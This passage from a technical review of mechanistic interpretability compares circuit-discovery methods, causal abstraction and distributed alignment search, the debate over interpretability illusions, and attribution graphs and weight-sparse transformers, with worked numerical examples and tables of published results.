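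|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 2.45% | 100% | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| DiscoGP, edges only | 2.97% | 100% | 100% | 57.5% |
| DiscoGP, edges and weights | 2.03% | 1.79% | 100% | 49.2% |

ACDC's circuit does no better than guessing, but the comparison is not quite fair. ACDC searched for a subgraph that works when the activations outside it are corrupted, whereas Yu and colleagues set those activations to zero. Corrupted activations are supposed to resemble the originals, because they keep whatever the two prompts have in common and change only what the researcher wants to study. Conmy and colleagues preferred them because zeros can push a network into states that it never reaches in normal use. DiscoGP's perfect score, on the other hand, may overstate how good its circuit is, since the shuffled network gave the most misleading results when learned masks were combined with zeros.

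The two kinds of subgraph now have different names. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the DiscoGP paper, introduces the word "sheaf" for a self-contained unit and presents it as an extension of the circuit, with weights selected as well as edges. Chen and colleagues select only edges. In their usage, a sheaf must perform the task with everything else set to zero, while a circuit may depend on patched activations. The two subgraphs of GPT-2 that share 4.1 per cent of their edges are sheaves in Chen and colleagues' sense.

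The five-node graph from the first section shows the difference. The path through A and C kept 83 per cent of the output when B took its value from another input, but only 42 per cent when B was set to zero. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the path is a circuit but not a sheaf. It would have to include B to be a sheaf.

### Circuits that researchers built in

Published circuits may contain mistakes, so researchers also test search methods on models with a known circuit. Tracr produces such models by compiling a short program into the weights of a transformer. Conmy and colleagues used two Tracr models, one that reverses a list (15 edges in its circuit) and one that calculates what share of the items so far are the letter x (10 edges).

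With zero ablation, ACDC perfectly recovered both known circuits, one for computing the share of x's and one for reversing a list, at every threshold. A common measure of recovery is the chance that a method ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge from outside it, where guessing scores 0.5. With corrupted activations, ACDC did badly on this measure, scoring 0.68 on the share of x's and 0.20 on list reversal. This was even though Conmy and colleagues had randomised the positions in the corrupted inputs, because otherwise the search missed every component that depends only on position.

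Edge Pruning also recovered two Tracr circuits perfectly. But Tracr's compiled weights look little like trained ones, so the InterpBench benchmark uses semi-synthetic models, which researchers train to follow a circuit specified in advance.

Success on such models shows that a method can find a circuit when there is one right answer and the graph has suitable units. It does not show that trained models meet those conditions. Chen and colleagues object that these tests assume a single correct mechanism, so they cannot be evidence that language models have one. A method could pass every test and still return one of many equally good subgraphs of GPT-2.

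Shi and colleagues' hypothesis tests allow a more direct comparison because they apply the same criteria to built-in circuits, which passed, and to the indirect-object circuit, which failed. Wang and colleagues may have missed some components, or GPT-2 may not perform this task in a compact, separable part of the network. The tests don't show which explanation is right, but they suggest that compiled models are a poor guide to what a circuit in GPT-2 looks like.

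*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found another difference when it compared pairs of same-sized circuits returned by the same method. It measured how often the more faithful circuit in a pair did worse on held-out data. For EAP-IG, this happened in 2.5 per cent of pairs on InterpBench and 24.4 per cent on a second group of tasks, labelled "Human". For an edge-based form of subnetwork probing, the rate was slightly lower on the second group, at 13.2 per cent compared with 16.2 per cent on InterpBench. Choosing the method with the lowest rate on InterpBench, EAP-IG, would therefore have meant choosing the one with the highest rate on the other tasks.

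### Equal scores, different circuits

The other common approach uses no reference circuit and rewards methods for finding circuits that stay faithful with few components. The best-known benchmark of this type is MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Makou and colleagues report that a version of EAP-IG performs best on it on average and that other gradient-based methods remain competitive. According to Chen and colleagues, this approach makes the same assumption as the built-in tests, since rewarding ever smaller circuits makes sense only if they shrink towards a common core.

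Faithfulness also depends on the type of ablation. Seth and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits for the indirect-object task in six models. When the rest of the network had corrupted activations, all six circuits recovered at least 91 per cent of the model's score. When those activations were set to zero instead, the circuits recovered between 24 and 100 per cent.

In July 2026, the same researchers compared several methods on GPT-2 small, with heads and MLPs as nodes. One of them, contextual decomposition (CD-T), splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the network. It uses neither gradients nor corrupted prompts. For each method, Seth and colleagues counted how many of 15 heads from the published circuit were among its 15 highest-ranked nodes.

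| Method | Faithfulness, corrupted activations | Faithfulness, zeros | Published heads in the top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

ACDC's low scores are weak evidence of how well its search works, because ACDC selects edges and the comparison forced its results into a fixed number of nodes. EAP and CD-T are about equally faithful overall, with each ahead on one measure, but CD-T's top 15 contains none of the published heads. The faithfulness scores alone don't show that the two methods disagree.

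The zero overlap may overstate the disagreement, because it covers only the top 15 nodes, while the faithfulness scores come from much larger circuits. At the same setting, circuits in two other models kept about 70 per cent of all nodes. CD-T's full circuit may therefore include published heads that it ranked lower. Each method also ran with only one random seed.

Instead, 12 of the 15 components that CD-T ranked highest were MLPs. DiscoGP also kept every MLP, whereas Wang and colleagues had counted none as part of their circuit. A method scored against a list of published heads gets no credit for finding MLPs, however much GPT-2 depends on them.

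## Causal abstraction: testing a network against an algorithm

A search like ACDC returns a set of edges, and the researcher still has to work out what they compute. In causal abstraction, the researcher instead starts by writing down an algorithm that could solve the task, then tests whether parts of the network behave like its steps. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this strategy "what-then-where". The researcher still has choices to make, but they are now about the algorithm and how to match it to the network.

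### Swapping a partial sum

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with an imaginary network that adds three digits, a, b and c. A person might add the first two and then the third:

```
S = a + b
output = S + c
```

The hypothesis is that the network does the same and holds S at some location L, such as one layer's activations at one token position.

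The algorithm and the network are both causal models. In *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), a causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a mechanism for each one that calculates its value from the others. An intervention replaces a mechanism with a fixed value. An alignment map assigns each variable of the algorithm to a separate part of the network and translates that part's activations into values of the variable. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the two always have matching effects.

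To test this, researchers use interchange interventions, which amount to patching the network and the algorithm in parallel. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source:

1. Run the algorithm on the source, which gives S = 9. Then run it on the base with S fixed at 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
2. Patch the activations at L from the network's run on the source into its run on the base.
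3. Check whether the network also outputs 12.

Without a swap, the network outputs 6 for the base and 15 for the source, so it can't reach 12 by copying either answer. But this pair is a weak test because each source number is 3 higher than its counterpart in the base, so swapping the sum of any two inputs raises the output by 6. A network that stored b + c at L would also output 12, from 1 + 11. If the source is (4, 5, 7) instead, the hypothesis still predicts 12, but the network storing b + c would output 13.

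Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

```
accuracy = swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's
           / all swaps tested
```

Three digits from 0 to 9 give 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of inputs. The network that stored b + c at L would match the algorithm on only 6.7 per cent of those pairs.

Even perfect accuracy does not show that the network calculates S. Suppose L held a and b as two separate numbers, and a later layer added all three numbers at once. Every swap would still give the predicted answer, and the algorithm would be a correct simplification of the network.

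Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a version of BERT they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their algorithm compares matching phrases and combines the results in a tree. They didn't expect perfect agreement, so they looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap worked. For almost every node in the tree, this group made up a significant share of the 1,000 examples tested. The groups were much smaller for a weaker network, which was right 46 per cent of the time, while BERT was right 88 per cent of the time.

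Probes trained on the same activations detected the relation between the two object phrases at nearly every location, but swaps succeeded at only a few. Much of the information a probe can detect therefore seems not to affect the answer.

### Distributed alignment search

The method above needs each variable to have its own activations. But a network may spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. Suppose the adding network has two neurons that mix S with c:

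```
h1 = S + 2c
h2 = 2S − c
output = (3·h1 + h2) / 5
```

| Run | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Source (4, 5, 6) | 21 | 12 | 15 |
| Base with h1 from the source | 21 | 3 | 13.2 |
| Base with h2 from the source | 9 | 12 | 7.8 |
| Base with h1 + 2·h2 from the source | 15 | 15 | 12 |

Swapping either neuron alone gives a wrong answer. The combination h1 + 2·h2 always equals 5S, and swapping it while leaving 2·h1 − h2 (which equals 5c) unchanged gives the predicted 12. The network therefore represents S along a direction that combines both neurons.

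*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns such directions. The method rotates the activations into new coordinates, assigns some of these to each variable, swaps them and rotates the result back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's more often.

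In its first two tests, the method found perfect alignments for variables that recorded whether two items were equal and whether one word entailed another. The researchers then found that the entailment representation broke down into separate representations of the two words, as when L holds a and b separately, but the equality representation did not.

### How Alpaca checks a price

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied an extended version of the search, Boundless DAS, to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Boundless DAS also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. They told Alpaca to answer yes if an amount lay between two prices and no otherwise, and it answered correctly 85 per cent of the time.

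They proposed four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly. The table shows the highest accuracy each reached at any of the layers and token positions tested, using the best of three training runs.

| Algorithm | Variables tested | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the amount above the lower price? | 0.90 |
| Left and right boundary | Is it above the lower price? Is it below the upper price? | 0.86 |
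| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the prices | 0.70 |
| Bracket identity | The two prices as a single range | 0.72 |

Since all four give the same answers on ordinary prompts, only swaps can distinguish them. For example, the base could be "Is $2.00 between $3.00 and $8.00?" and the source "Is $9.50 between $4.00 and $9.00?" The answer to both is no. The source amount is above its lower price, so swapping that fact into the base should change the answer to yes, because $2.00 is below $8.00. Swapping in the source's midpoint or its whole range should leave the answer at no.

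With a random rotation instead of a learned one, the accuracies were about 0.50 for the two boundary algorithms and 0.60 for the others. The boundary algorithms therefore did better with the learned rotation despite their lower baseline. Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the boundaries. The two boundary algorithms are compatible, since "left boundary" leaves the upper check inside the final step. The study provides little evidence about algorithms that nobody proposed. The researchers write that even an accuracy of 100 per cent would identify a correct causal structure but perhaps "not the only correct abstraction".

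The alignment generalized to new prompts. A rotation learned with prices of $5.49 and $8.49 reached an accuracy of 0.95 with prices of $2.51 and $5.51. Accuracy was 0.83 both when irrelevant text preceded the instruction and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False". On questions that Alpaca got wrong, the boundary algorithm still reached 0.71, which suggests that the model was using the same method but narrowly missing the answer.

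These checks matter because the search can find structure by accident. In a model of the same design with random weights, accuracies ranged from 0 to 69 per cent depending on the token. Always guessing the most common answer would score 66 per cent. The researchers also found a representation in the random model that shifted its output towards the words "dog" and "give". But on the new prompts, the random model's accuracy fell to zero.

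The result locates two variables, each taking up 5 to 10 per cent of the representation. They are available around layer 10, shortly after the model reads the amount, and later layers copy them to the final token. The result supports an algorithm without identifying the heads, MLPs or edges that calculate these variables. Wang and colleagues' indirect-object study instead named components first and then inferred an algorithm.

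### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention changes a variable and checks that the output changes as predicted. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues developed a related test in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. It changes whatever the hypothesis treats as irrelevant and checks that the network's behaviour stays the same.

The hypothesis is a graph of the quantities that are supposed to matter, with a claim about which part of the network holds each one. For the adding network, the hypothesis might be that L affects the output only by carrying a + b, and that another location, M, affects it only by carrying c. On the input (1, 2, 3), causal scrubbing could replace the activations at L with those from (0, 3, 8), because the first two digits still add up to 3. It could also replace the activations at M with those from (7, 7, 3), and the activations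 of any part outside the hypothesis with those from a random input. If the hypothesis is right, the output should still be 6. If later layers also relied on something else at L, the output would usually change. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains after many such replacements.

Vague hypotheses pass this test more easily. If the hypothesis is only that L depends on a and b, replacements can come only from inputs with the same a and b, so the hypothesis has fewer chances to fail. Treating the whole network as one node allows no replacements that could change the answer, so that hypothesis always passes. A high score therefore means more when the hypothesis is specific. Chan and colleagues used the method to refine an account of induction in a small language model, and to study how another model decides whether brackets are balanced.

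Interchange ablation fits into this scheme. A researcher who proposes a subgraph as the circuit for a task claims that the nodes outside it can take their activations from other inputs, but may not specify what the nodes inside compute. *Causal Abstraction* uses one mathematical language to describe patching, circuit analysis, causal scrubbing and sparse autoencoders as ways of relating a network to a simpler causal model.

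### A circuit without minimality

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use this language to define a circuit. They treat a task as a set of inputs. A circuit for a model on that task is a causal model that meets three conditions:

- Its input variable ranges over the task's inputs.
- Its intermediate variables have real-number values.
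- A path leads from the input to an output variable that equals the model's output on every input in the task.

The definition does not require a circuit to be minimal, because finding the smallest one is computationally intractable. Every model therefore has a circuit for every task, because a graph with a single variable that computes the model's whole output in one step qualifies. Sun and Toneva also accept that circuits are not unique, since adding a variable that does nothing, or describing an existing variable in different coordinates, produces another circuit.

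Their definition is stricter than earlier ones because the outputs must match exactly. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads would not meet it, since they only approximate GPT-2's output. But the definition is very loose about intermediate steps, because the conditions as written tie only the output variable to the model. A graph that adds b and c first would be a circuit for the adding network even if the network itself added a and b first.

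An algorithm comes in at a further stage as an "interpretation", a causal model that abstracts a circuit and whose output stays within a chosen margin of error. One circuit can have several interpretations, and one interpretation can fit several circuits. A later section covers Méloux and colleagues' counts of such cases in small networks trained on the logical function XOR. Sun and Toneva therefore count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

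They estimate this with a score that is high when the representations in two families of models are hard to tell apart. To check the score, they wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 transformers for each procedure. The four procedures that sort the list averaged 0.43 when compared with each other, but only 0.01 when compared with the two that count. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within their own families, but 0.13 across the two. Two researchers could therefore agree that two models work alike without agreeing on a unique circuit for either. The language-model comparison still depends on earlier circuit research, because Sun and Toneva generated variants of those models by altering components outside the published circuits.

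### The dispute over dormant pathways

Distributed alignment search selects directions because swapping them changes the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a swap can succeed through a route that the network does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

```
h1 = x     h2 = 0     h3 = x
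output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x
```

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping h3 changes the output to 5, as expected, since h3 carries the signal. Swapping the direction that combines h1 and h2 equally has the same effect, even though h1 is disconnected from the output and h2 is dormant, because it is always zero in normal runs. The sum h1 + h2 is 1 in the base and 5 in the source, so the swap adds 4, split equally between them. The variation in h1 thus switches on h2, giving h1 = 3, h2 = 2 and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

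Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small by returning to the indirect-object task and training directions to carry the order of the first two names. Patching in the opposite order should make the model choose the wrong name. They trained directions in the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the part of each direction that could not affect the output. In the table, a fall of 100 per cent means that the model favours neither name on average.

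| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect but almost none of the residual-stream direction's effect. Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an illusion and the residual-stream result a success. They expect such illusions to be common, since at least three quarters of the dimensions inside this MLP have no effect on its output.

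Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". In the three-unit network, they apply the removal test to h3, which both sides consider genuine. Removing its disconnected part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so h3 would also be an illusion by this test.

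That calculation depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length restores the output to 5. But in this three-unit network, every direction that affects the output, including the supposedly illusory one, leaves the same rescaled vector, so the network cannot show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between the two directions artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden layer swaps their roles. They argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix different components.

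Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 evidence is more practical. The MLP direction changed only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they would count as a failure to find anything. They reproduced the contrast: accuracy was about 4 per cent in the MLP and 70 per cent in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference because several components often contribute to one signal, and three that each removed half of the difference could together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained this way may only insert the source's answer, and would probably fail on other facts.

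Both sides thus agree that the layer 8 MLP contributes little to this task in normal operation, but they disagree about whether a route that becomes active only under intervention is part of the network's causal structure. Wu and colleagues would consider well-supported examples of such routes interesting evidence of latent structure. The backup heads in the indirect-object circuit raised a similar question, but they take over when other heads fail, and there is no sign that the MLP route does anything similar.

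*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how a learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. It proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can exceed the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. If this approximation holds for the MLP in the table, the learned direction contributes about 47 per cent and everything else about −55 per cent, for a total of −8 per cent. The residual-stream direction also has a larger effect than the whole activation, so even the success case may overstate how strongly GPT-2 uses that direction.

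The training objective accounts for most of this excess, because distributed alignment search usually rewards larger effects without limit. In one small model, a direction learned this way at a point just before the output had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the objective to reward matching the effect of full replacement instead of exceeding it, the learned direction came close to matching it in tests on 14 models. They recommend comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation, which requires no training. That comparison would have raised doubts about the MLP direction.

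### Maps that fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that, under five assumptions, every algorithm that gives the right answers is then an abstraction of every network that does:

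- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the layers.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each layer still contains enough information to identify the input. A flexible map can recover the input, compute the value that any proposed variable would have, and label the activations with that value. After a swap, it can produce activations that make the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm requires. For the adding network, such a map could support "add b and c first" just as well as "add a and b first", because the map itself computes the intermediate sum that the researcher then attributes to the network.

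Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with between 31 and 410 million parameters. Their algorithm for the indirect-object task determines whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. A small reversible neural network used as the map reached 100 per cent accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but a sufficiently complex map reached near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training.

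These maps generalised to new sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when the training and test sentences used different names. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Tests on unfamiliar inputs, like those in the Alpaca study, therefore rule out some of the maps the theorem allows.

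Restricting the map is another defence, but each restriction is an assumption about how networks store information. Leaving the activations as they are means assuming that each variable has its own neurons. Allowing only rotations means assuming that each variable has its own directions, as in the linear representation hypothesis. In the two-neuron example, S can be found with a rotation but not in the unrotated activations. High accuracy with rotations therefore supports a joint claim that the network follows the algorithm and that it stores the variables along directions. Low accuracy could mean that either part of the claim is wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their search in Alpaca might miss variables stored in a highly non-linear way.

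Sutter and colleagues tested a small network trained to compare the items within each of two pairs and decide whether both pairs match or both don't. Rotations located the results of these comparisons in the early layers but did much worse in the third, while non-linear maps located them in every layer. The network may have stopped using these results by the third layer, or it may store them differently there. Causal abstraction alone doesn't determine which explanation is right.

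There may be other grounds for choosing a map. Salhan and Voudouris, in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggest allowing only maps that fit the rules linguists use to describe a language. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, rotations became more accurate as the Pythia model got better at the task, as one would expect if they were tracking something the model had learned. The researchers say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis for this task, though they cannot justify that formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so even they may learn part of the task.

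## Attribution graphs and weight-sparse models

Most automated searches return circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) points out that these large components do many unrelated things across different texts. Single neurons are often no easier to interpret. Researchers therefore went back to using features as nodes, as *Zoom In* had proposed, but took the features from a second trained network.

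One early example, *Sparse Feature Circuits* by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, these circuits needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a model's behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI have since tried to get smaller circuits. Anthropic draws a graph for one prompt at a time, using a more readable stand-in for the model, while OpenAI trains models to have few connections.

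### Building the stand-in

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer represents, but not how the layer computes it. Ameisen and colleagues used a transcoder instead, which reads the input of an MLP and learns to predict its output using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

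```
features at layer k = JumpReLU(encoder at k × residual stream at k)

predicted MLP output at layer m
    = sum over layers k ≤ m of (decoder from k to m × features at k)
```

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The researchers trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In the largest Haiku transcoder, an average of 235 features were active on each token.

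A replacement model uses the predictions in place of the real MLP outputs and keeps the original attention layers. The best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. The predicted MLP outputs had an average normalised error of 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku.

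These errors build up from layer to layer, so the researchers correct them separately for each prompt. They record the difference between the predicted and actual MLP outputs and add it back as fixed values, called error nodes. If an MLP adds 10 in some direction and the features predict 8, the error node supplies the missing 2. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, at their values in the original run. This corrected version, the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error node would have supplied all 10 if the features had predicted nothing.

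### From millions of edges to a diagram

Once these values are frozen, the total input to each feature is a simple sum. The nodes of the attribution graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the likely output tokens. The strength of an edge from one feature to another is

```
edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t
```

For example, using invented numbers, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" might receive 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a feature for Texas, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a feature for capitals and 0.3 from an error node, for a total of 3.5. These edges depend on the prompt, both through the activation and through the frozen attention patterns that carry information between words, whereas an edge in *Zoom In* was a weight and stayed the same for every image.

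Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. An algorithm estimates how much each node influences the output through all the paths that lead there, ignoring whether the effect is positive or negative. By default it keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of this influence, and then the edges responsible for about 98 per cent of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary. The table shows what different node thresholds do to the graph for one prompt, which ends in an unfinished acronym. The score is the share of the nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for, with more important nodes counting for more. (The researchers call it completeness, but it differs from Wang and colleagues' criterion of that name.)

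| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers then label the features and group related ones by hand into "supernodes". In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "Digital", each in different contexts or capitalisations. The researchers merged them because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method handled every case. They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the final diagrams explain, because the diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that indicate that the prompt is a maths problem.

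### From Dallas to Austin

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Haiku. One of its prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might find the state first and then its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. After grouping, the main path through the graph looks like this:

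```
Dallas ────► Texas ───────────┐
                              ▼
capital ───► say a capital ─► say Austin ───► "Austin"
```

The graph therefore contains the intermediate step, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two-step route exists alongside a shortcut.

This description is of the replacement model. After settling the feature labels and groups, the researchers tested whether it also holds for Haiku by changing Haiku's own activations. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku gave answers that were not capitals. They then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California. When they substituted these for the Texas features in the original prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Swaps needed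 a stronger intervention when the inserted features did not represent a US state.

Because of how the interventions work, a change to one feature is nearly certain to have the predicted effect on features it feeds directly, so the effects further along the path and on the answer are more informative. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the model's answers for this reason, which makes "Sacramento" the best evidence in the example. Setting features to zero often changed too little, so the researchers usually intervened more strongly, setting them to negative multiples of their original values. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is necessary because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

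The results for addition were less consistent. To complete "36+59=", Haiku appears to use one path to estimate the sum and another to work out its last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the answer was 91.

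### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as a biased sample of successes, which can show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is. In one of their best-known results, Claude 3.5 Haiku selects possible rhyme words before starting the line that will end with one. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder lacked the right features for the rest, or the model does not always plan.

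Ameisen and colleagues also compared the graphs with the original network more systematically, by switching off every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measuring the effect on later features. The correlation between these effects and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72. They also applied the same disturbance to the original model and to the local replacement model. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the two models diverged considerably over later layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for a few steps than for a long chain.

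A transcoder can also predict every activation correctly and still get the mechanism wrong. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path through seven features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. But features for Copenhagen and Denmark seemed to reinforce each other along the way, and the merged graph cannot show this. If Haiku or any other model works like that, the simpler graph is misleading.

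### What the graphs cannot explain

The most serious gap is attention. Because the method freezes the attention patterns, it shows what information moved between words but not why. It covers the OV circuits and leaves out the QK circuits. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" raised the probability of "Sally" now, but it omits how an induction head would have found "Sally", which is by matching the two uses of "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues concede that in this case their method could be considered a step backwards from the work on two-layer models. With multiple-choice questions, the graph shows that Haiku answers "B" because some feature marked B as correct, but not how the model identified the correct option.

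Error nodes can also hide the mechanism. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so researchers cannot trace a path back past them. When Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malicious code, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not find where the refusal came from.

Attribution graphs omit inactive features unless someone adds them, but these features can matter too. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. Its answer about a familiar person therefore depends partly on those features being inactive.

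Researchers also cannot easily combine the graphs into a general circuit. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The problem was worse with larger transcoders, whose features were more specialised. Building a general circuit from the weights between features, which do not depend on the prompt, is also difficult because many large weights connect features that are never active together and so have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they looked only at features involved in addition. They write that the ideal circuit would have units and edges that hold for every input, and that their own graphs fall short of this.

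### Work on attention, neurons and open models

Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers addressed the attention problem by tracing how pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side, lead a head to attend to a word. Gao and colleagues consider this progress but note that it seldom yields simple circuits, because the computation is spread over many heads. Barez and colleagues describe a different solution from 2026, in which Draye and colleagues fine-tuned a language model so that each head attended to only a few tokens. The model performed almost as well as before, and its attribution graphs had fewer intermediate components. However, these graphs describe the fine-tuned model, whose attention was deliberately made different from the original's.

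At first, only Anthropic could examine Haiku in this way. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library that draws attribution graphs for popular models with downloadable weights, so people outside Anthropic can now check a graph against the network it is supposed to describe. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, hosts the interactive graphs, and staff from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other organisations have published replications and extensions there.

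Other researchers question whether a stand-in is needed. Ameisen and colleagues found transcoder features considerably better than neurons on every measure once they had set weakly active neurons to zero. But Arora and colleagues' circuit for subject-verb agreement suggests that neurons can be adequate nodes for some tasks. Wu and Barez (2026) adapted EAP-IG, a gradient-based search, to find circuits for single prompts in the original network. Neither approach introduces transcoder errors. Barez and colleagues point out that anyone who publishes a transcoder-based circuit must also show that the transcoder is faithful to the model.

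### Training a network with few connections

Gao and colleagues make the related criticism that circuits built from learned features may reflect the chosen abstraction as well as the model's own mechanism. They instead train a transformer in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduce the number of weights they keep, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

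In weight-sparse models, missing connections mark much of a circuit's boundary, as they do in brains. Nodes can therefore be very small. Each is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Apart from the smaller units, this definition is close to the one in *Zoom In*.

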